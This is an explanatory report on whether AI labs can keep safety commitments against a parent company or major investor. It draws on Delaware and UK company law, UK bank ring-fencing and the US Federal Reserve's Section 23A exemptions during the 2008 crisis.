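# Can a safety-focused AI lab stay independent inside a larger parent company?

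## What a parent company can do to a subsidiary, and what is meant to stop it

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made safety commitments, promises to test, limit, delay or refuse uses of their AI that could cause harm. Many of these companies, usually called labs, belong to or rely on a larger company. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 and owns it outright. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own boards but have taken money and computing power from larger technology companies. Whether a safety commitment can survive when the larger company wants something else depends partly on the people involved and partly on company law. The law is easier to examine, and judges and legislators developed most of it in response to disputes unrelated to AI.

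In the simplest conflict, a lab's managers want to hold back a new model for three months of further testing, but the parent company has promised its customers a product built on that model and wants it released now. Nobody has broken a law, and both sides may sincerely believe they have judged the risk correctly. In an ordinary subsidiary, meaning a company that another company controls, the parent gets its way. It has several means of doing so, most of which require no argument about safety.

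### The owner's ordinary powers

A parent company owns enough of another company, its subsidiary, to choose its directors. If the parent holds all the shares, the subsidiary is wholly owned. Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's board manages its business, and the holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The main exception is for boards whose directors serve staggered terms, but a parent that holds all the votes can end the staggering. A company cannot use its bylaws to make removal harder. In 2017 Vice Chancellor Glasscock, a judge of Delaware's business court, found that a bylaw requiring a two-thirds vote to remove directors conflicted with the statute. Under section 228 of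 the Delaware Code, shareholders with enough votes can also act without a meeting or prior notice by signing a written consent, unless the company's charter rules this out.

In the dispute over the model, the parent could replace the lab's board in an afternoon, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive and approve the release. It will rarely need to go that far, because it has other powers over the lab. It usually sets the lab's budget, and it can reassign the safety researchers to a product team, where they answer to different managers. If it also supplies the computing power, it can stop a testing programme by giving the chips to another division. Using any of these powers would look like routine management from outside, and nobody would have to overrule a safety decision on the record.

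The parent can also rewrite the subsidiary's charter, formally called its certificate of incorporation. According to the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a Delaware company can amend its charter, including its stated purposes, with a board resolution and the approval of a majority of the outstanding shares. The parent of a wholly owned lab can therefore remove a safety commitment from the lab's charter unless someone else has the power to block the change.

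Delaware has gone further and settled whose interests the subsidiary's directors should serve. The leading authority is Justice Walsh's 1988 opinion in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp*. Panhandle, a natural gas pipeline group, decided in August 1986 to spin off its wholly owned exploration business, Anadarko, to Panhandle's own shareholders on 1 October. It first set about revising the gas contracts between the two companies. Talks between their staffs broke down, and Anadarko's board met to settle the matter on 30 September, the last day of Panhandle's ownership. Five of the seven directors took part, and only one of them, James Rodgers, had no affiliation with the Panhandle group. Anadarko's general counsel advised the board that it owed a duty to the people about to become shareholders, and that approving the unfair contracts would breach it. Rodgers and Robert Allison,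 who sat on both companies' boards, objected to the terms, but Panhandle's president, its chairman and an officer of two other Panhandle subsidiaries outvoted them three to two.

Anadarko said the new contracts were ruinous because they required it to settle Panhandle's past obligations for less than ten cents on the dollar and to cover a potential liability of several billion dollars to Algeria's state oil company. The three directors resigned the next day. Their successors voted unanimously to rescind the contracts, and Anadarko sued.

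It lost. Walsh acknowledged the "obvious one-sidedness of the agreements" and held that this did not matter, because the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders". Investors had already traded about three million Anadarko shares in advance of the handover, but until 1 October Panhandle owned the whole company, and the directors owed those investors nothing. The case was about money, and it gives no board permission to break the law. Still, its logic reaches the delayed model. A director of a wholly owned Delaware lab who votes for more testing has to defend the vote as good for the parent. Often that is possible, since a harmful release can cost the parent lawsuits and customers. Once the parent has weighed those costs for itself and still wants the release, though, the director has little left to argue. (A federal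 court in Washington concluded in 1998 that such directors do owe duties to the subsidiary itself, so the point is not quite beyond dispute in the United States.)

British law gives a parent similar power, although a director in Britain owes duties to the company on whose board he or she sits and cannot simply take the parent's orders. The director's central duty is to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, and the only member of a wholly owned subsidiary is its parent. The parent can also change the board. Under section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders may remove a director by ordinary resolution, which takes a simple majority, regardless of any agreement with the director. The Act's official explanatory note adds that they must do so at a meeting, to secure the director's right to be heard. A British director who resists the release thus gets special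 notice, a hearing and perhaps, as Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office* points out, compensation for the lost post, but none of these delays the model for long.

British practice offers one way round section 168. An article on the legal website Mondaq describes shares that carry extra votes, for example three to one, so that a director who holds enough of them can block their own removal. A lab's founders could ask for such shares when they sell, but they would have to keep part of the company, and many buyers want all of it.

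### When outsiders own part of the company

Minority shareholders, the outside owners of whatever part of a subsidiary the parent does not hold, change the legal position considerably. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) summarises the law. A controlling shareholder owes a duty of loyalty to the company and to the minority when it uses its control. If it takes a benefit for itself at the minority's expense, the court applies the "entire fairness" test, under which the defendants must prove that both the price and the process were fair. This replaces the usual "business judgment rule", which presumes that directors acted faithfully. Such cases often survive an early motion to dismiss, so the parent faces years of expensive litigation even if it eventually wins. If Anadarko's shares had reached the public a day before the board met, Panhandle would have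 had to defend its contracts under the entire fairness test.

Delaware has since made the test easier to avoid. In 2024 its Supreme Court held that a controlling shareholder could return to the lenient rule only with approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the minority shareholders. Under a March 2025 statute, either approval is enough unless the controller is buying the minority out, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged the statute. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority owner for an asset tied to an Idaho wind project, at a price that rose from $107 million to $117 million, with a committee's approval but no minority vote. The court upheld the statute in February 2026 without deciding whether the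 price was fair. Under the amended Delaware Code, the fact that a parent picked a director is not in itself evidence that the director lacks independence.

These rules protect minority shareholders' financial interests. An outside shareholder in a lab could object if the parent took the lab's best model for much less than it was worth, but would have less reason to object to an early release, which may profit the minority as much as the parent. Outside shareholders make it harder for a parent to treat the subsidiary as one more department. That may help cautious managers, but the shareholders have no particular reason to want caution.

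### The protective tools

A subsidiary needs protections beyond the default rules to be able to refuse its parent. The strongest is the ring-fence, a set of legal rules that separates a subsidiary's money, management and risks from those of the rest of its group. The best-known examples are in banking. A ring-fence should work because a public regulator enforces it and the parent cannot waive it.

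Most other protections are private arrangements. One is to appoint independent directors, board members who don't work for the parent or the management and have no significant financial tie to either. They have no salary or shares at stake, so they should be able to judge the parent's requests on their merits, but they could still lose their seats if the parent has the power to remove them. Under the Delaware Code, a company's charter can limit this power by giving one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, whom only the holders of that class can then remove without cause. The charter can also give those directors more than one vote each.

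A charter protection is a limit on the owner, written into a company's founding documents or the contract by which the owner bought it, and is meant to make a promise legally binding. A Delaware charter can take a decision away from the board and give it to someone else, so a lab's charter could in principle reserve the release of models to a safety committee. It can also require a supermajority vote for certain changes, and under the Delaware Code only the same supermajority can repeal that requirement. An 80% threshold stops a parent that holds 60% of the shares, but not one that holds all of them. If the promise is in a purchase contract, there may be no one left to enforce it unless the contract names someone outside the corporate group who can, because the people who negotiated it have usually sold their shares and the parent that made the promise now owns the company.

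A veto share, also called a golden share, addresses that gap. It has little or no economic value but lets its holder block certain changes. Delaware law protects it by requiring a majority of a class of shares to approve any amendment that harms that class's special rights. If an outside trust holds the only share in its class, a parent with every other share still cannot vote those rights away. A trust can also hold shares that elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes such an arrangement at the company. A veto works only against steps that need the holder's consent, such as a sale of the company or a change to its charter, so it cannot make an owner pay for another three months of testing.

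### The public benefit corporation

AI labs have emphasised another tool, the public benefit corporation, a US company form that Delaware authorised in 2013, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. This should free directors from any duty to put profit first, so a board that loses money by delaying a model has a clear legal answer to a shareholder who complains.

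The form is much weaker at forcing a board to delay. Directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to benefit. They meet their legal duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce those duties, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In an unlisted lab worth $100 billion, that means $2 billion of stock. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

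These rules have almost no force against the parent of a wholly owned subsidiary. The parent is the only shareholder who could sue over neglect of the public purpose, and it can also remove the subsidiary's public benefit status. Removal used to require two-thirds of the outstanding shares. *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (Micheletti, 2020) describes the amendments that reduced this to a simple majority. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter, subject to the limits already described.

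*Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, was the first ruling from Delaware's business court to address public benefit corporations, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the facts. MPower Financing, a student-loan company and public benefit corporation, ran short of cash in early 2025 and was about to breach the terms of its debts. Two of its existing lenders offered new financing, which could raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors took advice and looked for other offers before accepting. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the highest price for control, as directors of an ordinary company must. The court held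 that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty and dismissed the claim.

This deference lets a safety-minded board turn down the highest bidder. It would also protect a board that gave safety little weight, provided its members were informed and had no conflict of interest. The plaintiffs in the case complained about price, and nobody argued that MPower's directors had neglected the public benefit.

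### Owned labs and dependent labs

MPower's story also shows how a company can lose its independence without anyone trying to buy it. The powers described so far belong to a parent, which controls a company by votes. A dependent lab has no parent, but it relies on a larger company for capital, computing power or sales. The law distinguishes the two fairly sharply. The Delaware Supreme Court does not presume that a shareholder with less than half the votes controls a company. Under the 2025 statute, such a shareholder counts as a controller only if it has the right to install a majority of the board, or if it holds at least a third of the votes and has managerial authority equivalent in effect to majority control.

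An investor below that line cannot dismiss the lab's directors, so if they vote to delay the model, the delay stands. Within the limits of its contracts with the lab, the investor can decline to join the next funding round, charge more for computing power or promote a competitor's model to its customers. It doesn't owe the duty of loyalty that binds a controlling shareholder, so it may bargain purely for itself. The lab's board can still refuse the investor's demands, but it must find the money to cope with the consequences. This position is much better than a subsidiary's if the lab has other suppliers and investors, but possibly not much better if it depends on one. MPower's directors were free to turn the lenders down, but the company would then probably have breached its debt agreements.

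### Four questions

How much any of these arrangements is worth depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who appoints the people who make the decision, and who can remove them?
2. Who can enforce the protection, and does that person have standing, information and the money for a lawsuit?
3. Who can change the protection, and by what vote?
4. Who controls the money, including the staff and computing power that money buys?

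A lab that is poorly protected in one area can lose its independence even if its other protections are strong. Suppose that an outside trust elects the lab's directors, can sue over a breach of the charter and must consent to any amendment. The directors vote for three months of testing. The parent respects the vote but cuts the lab's computing budget by half. The tests do not take place, even though the parent has complied with every formal protection.

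Legal documents are enough to answer the first three questions fairly well, but they are a poor guide to what happens under pressure. Evidence about that has to come from companies where an owner and a protected subsidiary wanted different things. Banks, drug companies, newspapers and an ice-cream maker have all had such protections, some for decades. A protection has survived pressure if the owner wanted something that it forbade, had the means to push for it, and did not get it. Many protections have never been tested this way, because the owner and the subsidiary agreed or business was good. Twenty years without such a conflict is weak evidence that a protection would hold in a serious dispute.

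A veto can work by discouraging the owner from ever asking, which leaves little trace, whereas failures tend to end in lawsuits, resignations and newspaper stories. The public record therefore probably contains a larger share of the failures than of the successes, so the known failures are not evidence that a veto is useless.

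## Britain's ring-fenced banks

Since 1 January 2019, the largest British banking groups have had to keep the deposits of households and small businesses in a separate subsidiary, known as a ring-fenced bank. The five groups that have one are Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

The policy was a response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, when taxpayers had to rescue large banks. Britain was unusually exposed because, according to Mondaq's *UK ring-fencing reform*, its banking sector was more than five times the size of its annual economic output. Trading losses in one part of a banking group could bring down the part that held people's current accounts, which left the government little choice but to save the whole group. In 2011 an Independent Commission on Banking, led by the economist John Vickers, recommended separating the two parts, and Parliament legislated for this in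 2013. The rules at first covered banks with more than £25 billion of retail deposits, according to *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), the latest review by HM Treasury, the finance ministry.

The owners of these banks have a strong reason to want the separation relaxed. Research that the Treasury cites found that retail deposits cost banks about 0.7 percentage points less than wholesale funding (money borrowed from markets and institutions) between 2010 and 2019. On £10 billion of funding, that saves £70 million a year. A parent would like its investment bank to share the saving, but the ring-fence largely prevents this.

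### How the separation works

A ring-fenced bank can take deposits and lend to households and businesses, but it cannot do most investment banking. It may sell its customers only simple derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a currency, an interest rate or some other price. With some exceptions, it may not lend to other financial institutions, because that would expose it indirectly to markets in which it may not trade. The group has to do the prohibited business through other subsidiaries.

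A ring-fenced bank also needs its own capital. The Bank of England requires it to hold between 75% and 90% of the loss-absorbing resources it would need if it had no parent. Most of the other requirements are in the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Before the bank pays a dividend to its parent, it must give the PRA reasonable notice and an assessment of how the payment will affect its capital. The bank does not need the PRA's consent, but the notice gives the PRA time to use its other powers.

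A ring-fenced bank may deal with the rest of its group "only on arm's length terms". If the group's investment bank wants to borrow £1 billion, the ring-fenced bank must charge what an unrelated lender would charge and hold capital against the risk of default. Its board reviews the policy on such deals every year, and its internal auditors check a sample of them. As far as practicable, it must also avoid relying on the rest of the group for income it could not do without.

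A well-capitalised bank could still stop working if its computers belonged to a bankrupt sister company. A ring-fenced bank may therefore buy regular services within its group only from companies that are inside the ring-fence or that do nothing except provide services. Its contracts for core services must not let a supplier cut it off because of something another group company has done or something that has happened to that company. An AI lab that runs on its parent's chips would need a similar rule.

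### The board and the regulator

Under the rulebook, a ring-fenced bank must be "able to take decisions independently of other members of its group". At least half of its board, not counting the chair, must be independent non-executive directors. The chair must also be independent and may not chair the board of any group company outside the ring-fence. No more than one-third of the whole board may be employees or directors of group companies outside the ring-fence.

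On a board with a chair and ten other members, at least five of the ten must be independent, and at most three of the eleven may come from the rest of the group. Under these rules, Anadarko's seven-member board could have had only two directors from the Panhandle group, not the three who pushed through the gas contracts.

A director does not count as independent if they have worked for the group in the past five years, had a material business relationship with it in the past three, or served on one of its boards for more than nine. A ring-fenced bank must publicly advertise vacancies for independent directors and have its own heads of risk and internal audit. It may still pay its staff in the parent's shares, provided that this does not encourage them to take excessive risks.

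The parent also keeps the shareholder's power to appoint and remove directors, including independent ones. Under the rulebook, the bank must fill an independent director's seat "as soon as reasonably possible" if the dismissal would otherwise leave it below the required half. A parent can therefore remove a troublesome director, but it has to replace them with someone who also passes the independence test, and the regulator will see the change.

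Enforcement is the biggest difference between the ring-fence and the private arrangements described earlier. The bank must be able to show the PRA that it complies with every rule, so enforcement does not depend on a shareholder being willing to sue. The PRA can also waive or modify its rules where they would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve their purpose, as long as this does not harm its objectives. According to Financial Institutions News' *PRA reviews ring-fencing rules* (2024), the PRA had made several modifications to the board rules for particular banks and saw grounds for letting such changes last longer. The board rules therefore vary between banks in practice.

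### Evidence on whether it works

No ring-fenced bank's parent has yet failed, so nobody knows whether the separation would hold in the situation Parliament designed it for. The nearest evidence comes from the United States, where older limits on banks' dealings with their affiliates were in force during the 2008 financial crisis. The British evidence covers how ring-fenced banks behave in ordinary times and how safe their lenders think they are.

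A panel led by Keith Skeoch spent a year gathering evidence from banks and regulators for the main official assessment, the Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022). The panel concluded that retail banking had become safer since the crisis and that ring-fencing had contributed. It found no evidence that banks were undermining the ring-fence, which is encouraging because they had both a motive to get around the rules and the legal resources to try. But the rules had been in force for only three years, and the pandemic had distorted much of the data.

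The panel was much less confident about what would happen in a collapse. Under the original plan, the authorities could rescue the retail bank and let the rest of the group go into insolvency. The Bank of England told the panel that insolvency would probably not be a credible option for the rest of the group, because it too performs functions the economy needs, such as corporate banking. The panel therefore judged that the plan would not be viable if a major bank failed. It credited a separate set of powers, the resolution regime, with reducing the "too big to fail" problem. Under that regime, the Bank of England can sell a failing bank or make its creditors bear the losses. The panel thought ring-fencing would protect the retail bank only in "some very narrow scenarios".

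Lenders seem to regard the separation as real. *The Ring-Fencing Bonus*, by Thanassoulis, Erten and Neamtu, examined nearly all sterling repo transactions, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or similar assets. After controlling for bank characteristics, it found that lenders charged ring-fenced groups lower rates. A summary of the research, *The ring-fencing bonus*, reports that the effect was stronger in periods of stress such as the Covid pandemic, and that a group could not obtain the same benefit by setting up a domestic retail subsidiary voluntarily. The proposed explanation is that the law requires the ring-fenced bank to hold enough liquid assets by itself, so lenders can trust that the group will not drain it. This is useful evidence for the value of public enforcement over a voluntary promise, although it measures lenders' beliefs and cannot show that they are right.

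Ring-fencing has also changed how the groups use their money. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026) treated the reform as a natural experiment. According to figures from this research reproduced by Finadium, the share funded by retail deposits rose by about 18 percentage points on average for assets that can go inside the ring-fence, such as mortgages, and fell by about 45 points for assets outside it. An earlier version, *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2021), found that the groups moved towards mortgages and away from corporate credit lines and underwriting. It also found that household credit became cheaper and lending standards did not fall. The Skeoch panel thought the effect on mortgage pricing was minor at most, and noted research that attributed about 10% of the fall in mortgage margins between 2013 and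 2019 to ring-fencing.

These results suggest that the rules do keep deposits away from the investment bank, the restriction the owner would most like to change. But some of the risk may have moved outside the ring-fence. In *Ring-fencing in financial networks*, Bardoscia and Pang (2023) used a mathematical model of how losses spread between banks and found that ring-fenced banks were insulated, while the exposure of the other banks could increase. The Skeoch panel also judged the parts of the groups outside the ring-fence less able to withstand a severe cash shortage.

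### The exemption for HSBC

The government made a large exception in March 2023, when the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, SVB UK, was failing. On 13 March the Bank of England sold it to HSBC's ring-fenced bank for £1. HSBC needed to put money into its new subsidiary quickly, but the arm's-length rule barred it from lending on preferential terms. The Treasury used emergency powers under the Banking Act 2009 to change the law the same day and allow such lending. HSBC provided more than £2 billion within days.

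The second change lasted longer. A bank acquired in a rescue ordinarily has four years before the ring-fencing rules apply to it, but SVB UK received an exemption with no end date, which was "a necessary condition of the sale", according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Amendments of the Law* (2023). Under the exemption, SVB UK must stay below the deposit threshold, and both its new business and any business that HSBC transfers to it must be similar to its previous business.

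Members of Parliament debated the second order in June (Hansard, *Draft Amendments of the Law (Resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited)*, 2023). No party opposed it, but Peter Grant of the Scottish National Party asked why an emergency measure had to be permanent. He pointed out that SVB UK was profitable and that HSBC had valued its gain on the purchase at about $1.5 billion. The minister, Andrew Griffith, replied that the exemption had been a precondition for finding a buyer and would keep affordable finance flowing to small companies. The head of the PRA supported the order. Vickers, whose commission had proposed ring-fencing, had already raised concerns about the exemption in an April interview (Bloomberg Law, *UK Bank Rules Architect Says SVB Rescue Punches Hole in System*, 2023).

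The exemption was narrow and public, and it helped protect depositors, as the regime was meant to do. It is still a warning about relying on the state. HSBC could not waive the rules itself, but it obtained a permanent change to them when the authorities urgently needed a buyer. A government that badly needed an AI company's help could come under similar pressure to change its rules.

### A higher threshold and a growth allowance

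Later changes have applied to the whole industry. In February 2025 the government raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion and exempted most retail-focused banks with little trading activity. That July the Chancellor promised to keep ring-fencing but reform it to support economic growth. The resulting Treasury review, published on 18 May 2026, proposed a "New Growth Allowance", which would let ring-fenced banks do a limited amount of business that the rules otherwise forbid.

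The limit would be 10% of a bank's risk-weighted assets for credit risk. To calculate these, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a percentage that reflects how risky it is. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of mortgages weighted at 20% and £30 billion of business loans weighted at 100%. It has lent £130 billion, but its risk-weighted assets are £20 billion plus £30 billion, or £50 billion, so its limit would be £5 billion.

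The limit would be slightly more than 10% of the bank's existing risk-weighted total of £50 billion, because HM Treasury's consultation of 14 July 2026, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, proposes to include the new business in the total from which the 10% is taken. If the new business carries only credit risk, and *x* is its risk-weighted amount in billions of pounds, the limit is *x* = 0.1 × (50 + *x*), or about £5.6 billion. The bank could then make about £5.6 billion of new loans weighted at 100%, or about £11 billion weighted at 50%. The Treasury proposes to average the figures over 36 months, so a bank could exceed the limit for a while if it had stayed well below it at other times. It estimates that the allowance could release up to £80 billion of financing across all the banks.

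On the same day, the PRA proposed deleting the three rules on shared services, including the one that stops suppliers from cutting off a bank when another company in its group is in trouble. It reasoned that newer rules, which require banks to keep critical services running during a failure, may already give enough protection.

The banks got only part of what they asked for. Some wanted to share funding across the ring-fence without holding capital against the risk. They had a lot to gain, because the five largest ring-fenced banks held £120 billion of liquidity above their own targets in September 2021, according to the Skeoch panel. The government refused because the two sides would have become financially dependent on each other. The protection survived this pressure from the owners, although the owners were divided, and some banks told the Treasury that such a change could damage depositors'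 confidence.

### The argument over loosening

The government argues that the rules now hold back growing companies. A business that needs a more complex product than its ring-fenced bank can sell must go to another part of the group or to a different lender, often at a higher cost. Ministers also argue that the resolution regime now provides much of the protection for which Parliament created ring-fencing, and that legislation contains too much technical detail. They want to move some of that detail into the PRA's rules, which the regulator could then adjust or waive for individual banks. This would make the regime easier to update, but also easier to weaken without much public attention.

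The Conservative opposition wants to go further and abolish ring-fencing. In a House of Lords debate on 8 July, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), its spokesman said that ring-fencing cost banks about £1.5 billion a year, a figure he attributed to the Skeoch panel, and that other major financial centres managed without it. Another peer replied that Skeoch had recommended keeping it. One speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate* described a familiar cycle in which calls to relax the rules raise fears that doing so will contribute to the next crisis.

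Much of this disagreement is about whether resolution can replace ring-fencing. Some respondents to an earlier Treasury consultation, *Aligning the ring-fencing and resolution regimes*, saw the two as complementary. The rescue of SVB UK showed that resolution can work quickly for a modest-sized bank with a willing buyer, but a group the size of Barclays would be much harder to sell. If resolution failed, a retail bank with its own capital and management would be valuable, even though the Skeoch panel doubted that the authorities could let the rest of the group collapse.

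The Financial Services and Markets Bill would change the underlying statute. The PRA would no longer have to make ring-fencing rules where other rules already achieve the same result, according to a minister's letter to a fellow peer (Stockwood, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). The bill went from the Lords to the Commons on 15 September 2026 and was still there on 27 November (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). The growth allowance needs a separate order, which the Treasury plans to lay in 2027 after the bill has passed, so the existing limits on what ring-fenced banks can do remain in force.

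## American banks and their affiliates in the 2008 crisis

Since 1933, American law has limited what a bank may do for its affiliates, the other companies under the same ownership. Banks had been making preferential loans to their affiliates, and Congress saw those loans as one cause of the banking crisis of the early 1930s. Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act caps such dealings, and Section 23B, which Congress added in 1987, requires them to be on market terms. Both sections were in force when the financial crisis began in 2007.

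In *From Gramm-Leach-Bliley to Dodd-Frank*, the legal scholar Saule Omarova (2011) studied the published letters in which the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, granted exemptions from Section 23A between 1996 and 2010. She explains that the section protects an insured bank from its affiliates' losses and stops the affiliates from sharing the advantages it gets from deposit insurance and emergency Fed loans. For most of its history it was a minor rule, because a separate law kept ordinary banks and investment banks apart. Congress repealed that prohibition in 1999, partly on the argument that Sections 23A and 23B would keep banks safe from their new affiliates. The two sections then became the main barrier between insured deposits and Wall Street trading.

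### How the limits work

The U.S. Code limits a bank's "covered transactions" with its affiliates, which include loans, guarantees and purchases of an affiliate's assets. These may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus (roughly its regulatory capital) with any one affiliate, or 20% with all affiliates together. An affiliate that borrows $100 must also pledge as collateral $100 of US government debt, $110 of state or local government debt, $120 of most other debt, or $130 of shares or property. It may not pledge bad loans or its own group's securities, and the bank may not normally buy bad loans from it.

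Suppose a bank has $50 billion of capital and surplus. It can have up to $5 billion in outstanding loans to its group's securities firm and up to $10 billion to all its affiliates combined. It has already lent $3 billion to the securities firm, $4 billion to a mortgage company and $2 billion to a leasing company. The securities firm now asks for another $2 billion. The $5 billion cap would allow this, but the $10 billion cap leaves room for only $1 billion. To borrow that $1 billion, the securities firm must pledge $1.2 billion of corporate bonds or $1.3 billion of shares. Under Section 23B, the bank must also charge at least what it would charge an unrelated borrower.

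The bank cannot get round the caps by lending the money to a hedge fund that uses it to buy bonds from the securities firm. If the proceeds of a loan reach an affiliate, the law treats it as a loan to that affiliate. The caps have a large exception for loans fully secured by US government debt, because the bank runs little risk on them.

These rules govern transactions but let the parent choose the bank's directors, so enforcement falls mainly to regulators. The law review article *Who's Looking Out for the Banks* argues that regulators have underenforced the limits and that nobody reliably protects a bank's interests inside a large financial group.

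The Fed could also exempt a transaction if it found this was in the public interest and consistent with the purposes of Section 23A. Before 2010 it could do this alone. It had used this power for years, for example to let several large banks lend securities to their own securities firms or borrow securities from them. Omarova found that in the letters granting these exemptions, the Fed looked carefully at the risk to the particular bank but did not discuss what the transactions might do to the financial system.

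### The exemptions of 2007

The American market for subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit, collapsed in June 2007. Investors and securities firms had been financing mortgage bonds with very short-term loans secured on those bonds. Lenders no longer knew what the bonds were worth and stopped accepting them as collateral. On 17 August the Fed cut the interest rate on its emergency loans to banks and extended their usual maximum term from overnight to thirty days. But the securities firms at the centre of the market were not banks and could not borrow directly from the Fed.

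Three days later the Fed exempted the three largest American banks from Section 23A so that they could lend cash to their groups' securities firms against mortgage bonds. The securities firms would then lend the cash to outside investors against the same bonds. Three foreign banks received similar exemptions for their American branches that autumn. The dates and affiliates below come from the Federal Reserve's list of its 2007 letters, and the limits come from the letters, as Omarova reports them.

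| Date (2007) | Bank | Securities affiliate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Citibank | Citigroup Global Markets | $25 billion |
| 20 August | Bank of America | Banc of America Securities | $25 billion |
| 20 August | JPMorgan Chase | J.P. Morgan Securities | $25 billion |
| 12 September | Deutsche Bank | Deutsche Bank Securities | $13 billion |
| 11 October | Barclays | Barclays Capital | $20 billion |
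| 12 October | Royal Bank of Scotland | Greenwich Capital Markets | $10 billion |

The six limits add up to $118 billion, although the banks may have lent much less. A bank analyst told Fortune (2007) that $25 billion was about 30% of Citibank's regulatory capital, roughly three times the ordinary cap for one affiliate. A Bank of America spokesman called its exemption "just a technicality" and said the bank had no plans to borrow from the Fed beyond the $500 million it had already announced. In October the Fed widened Citibank's exemption to cover Citigroup's securities firm in London.

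The Fed defended the exemptions by arguing that the money was meant for outside investors and that the securities firms were only passing it on. It considered this the fastest and cheapest way to reach a market that had run out of credit. It also required the securities firm to pledge collateral worth more than the loan and the bank to revalue that collateral every day, and Section 23B still applied. The exemptions were temporary. In a March 2010 letter to Citigroup, the Fed ended the bank's exemption on the grounds that financial markets had improved and emergency loans had returned to their usual overnight term.

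Omarova doubts that the conditions gave much protection. Daily revaluation works well for bonds that trade every day, but the Fed had stepped in because these bonds hardly traded. She also points out that the securities firms created and dealt in the same bonds and could have failed if the market had stayed shut. Rescuing the market therefore meant rescuing the affiliates. If the bonds had fallen further and the borrowers had defaulted, the insured banks could have taken losses that Section 23A was supposed to protect them from.

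### From Bear Stearns to General Motors

The next exemptions were larger. On 16 March 2008 JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns, an investment bank close to failure. In a letter of 1 April, the Federal Reserve allowed JPMorgan's bank to lend to affiliates, or guarantee their debts, up to 50% of its capital and surplus in connection with the takeover. The bank in the example above could have put $25 billion at risk under this exemption, compared with the ordinary limit of $10 billion for all its affiliates. The Fed reasoned that the exemption would keep Bear Stearns funded and help JPMorgan absorb it in an orderly way. It required full collateral and a guarantee from the parent, and it reduced the limit by a sixth of the original amount each quarter until the exemption expired in October 2009. In July 2008 it also let the bank take over a portfolio of Bear Stearns derivatives in a transaction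 worth about $44 billion.

After Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve began granting general exemptions as well as considering individual requests. Its notice that month let any member bank finance securities that its affiliates would normally have funded in the tri-party repo market, a large market for short-term secured loans in which a third bank handles the cash and collateral. A second general exemption let banks buy certain short-term debt from their groups' money market funds when investors were rushing to withdraw.

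Two cases at the end of 2008, both in the Federal Reserve's list of its letters from that year, were less closely related to the original problem. In one, the Fed let Wachovia's bank buy up to $7 billion of hard-to-sell securities from its affiliates. According to Omarova, the affiliates needed the money to buy these securities back from customers, after regulators accused them of misleading the customers about how easy the securities were to sell. The exemption helped the customers, but it also moved the cost of financing the settlement onto an insured bank, at least until its parent repurchased the securities.

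The other case involved GMAC, formerly the finance arm of the carmaker General Motors (GM), which still owned a large stake in it. Section 23A was designed to keep bank deposits out of speculative finance, but it also severely limited how many loans GMAC's bank could make to buyers of GM cars, because the money ended up with GM. To help rescue GM, the Fed lifted the limit on 24 December 2008 so that people could go on buying its cars. It required GMAC to promise to cover the bank's losses and to back the promise with collateral equal to 10% of the exempted business. In May 2009 the Fed granted a new exemption, with no end date, that also covered loans for car dealers. It dropped the collateral requirement, explaining that the Treasury was putting more money into GMAC, which would help the company keep its promise.

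Parent companies make such promises throughout the letters. The promises are least reliable when the bank most needs them, because whatever damages the affiliates often damages the parent too. In April 2009 the Fed let a bank owned by CIT, a large business lender, acquire $5.66 billion of student-loan assets from affiliates. The government guaranteed the loans, so the risk was low, but the Fed also relied on CIT's commitment to reimburse losses for five years. CIT filed for bankruptcy less than seven months later.

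### Whether the Fed was right

Omarova argues that the Fed in effect dismantled Section 23A during the crisis. She accepts that its choices "may have been well justified, if not inevitable", since the alternative might have been a collapse of the whole financial system, which would have hurt the insured banks too. But the law required exemptions to be consistent with the purposes of Section 23A, and she objects that these could not honestly be described that way, because they deliberately exposed banks to their affiliates and passed the benefits of government support to those affiliates. If financial groups learn that the Fed will lift the limits in every crisis, they have less reason to keep their affiliates safe beforehand.

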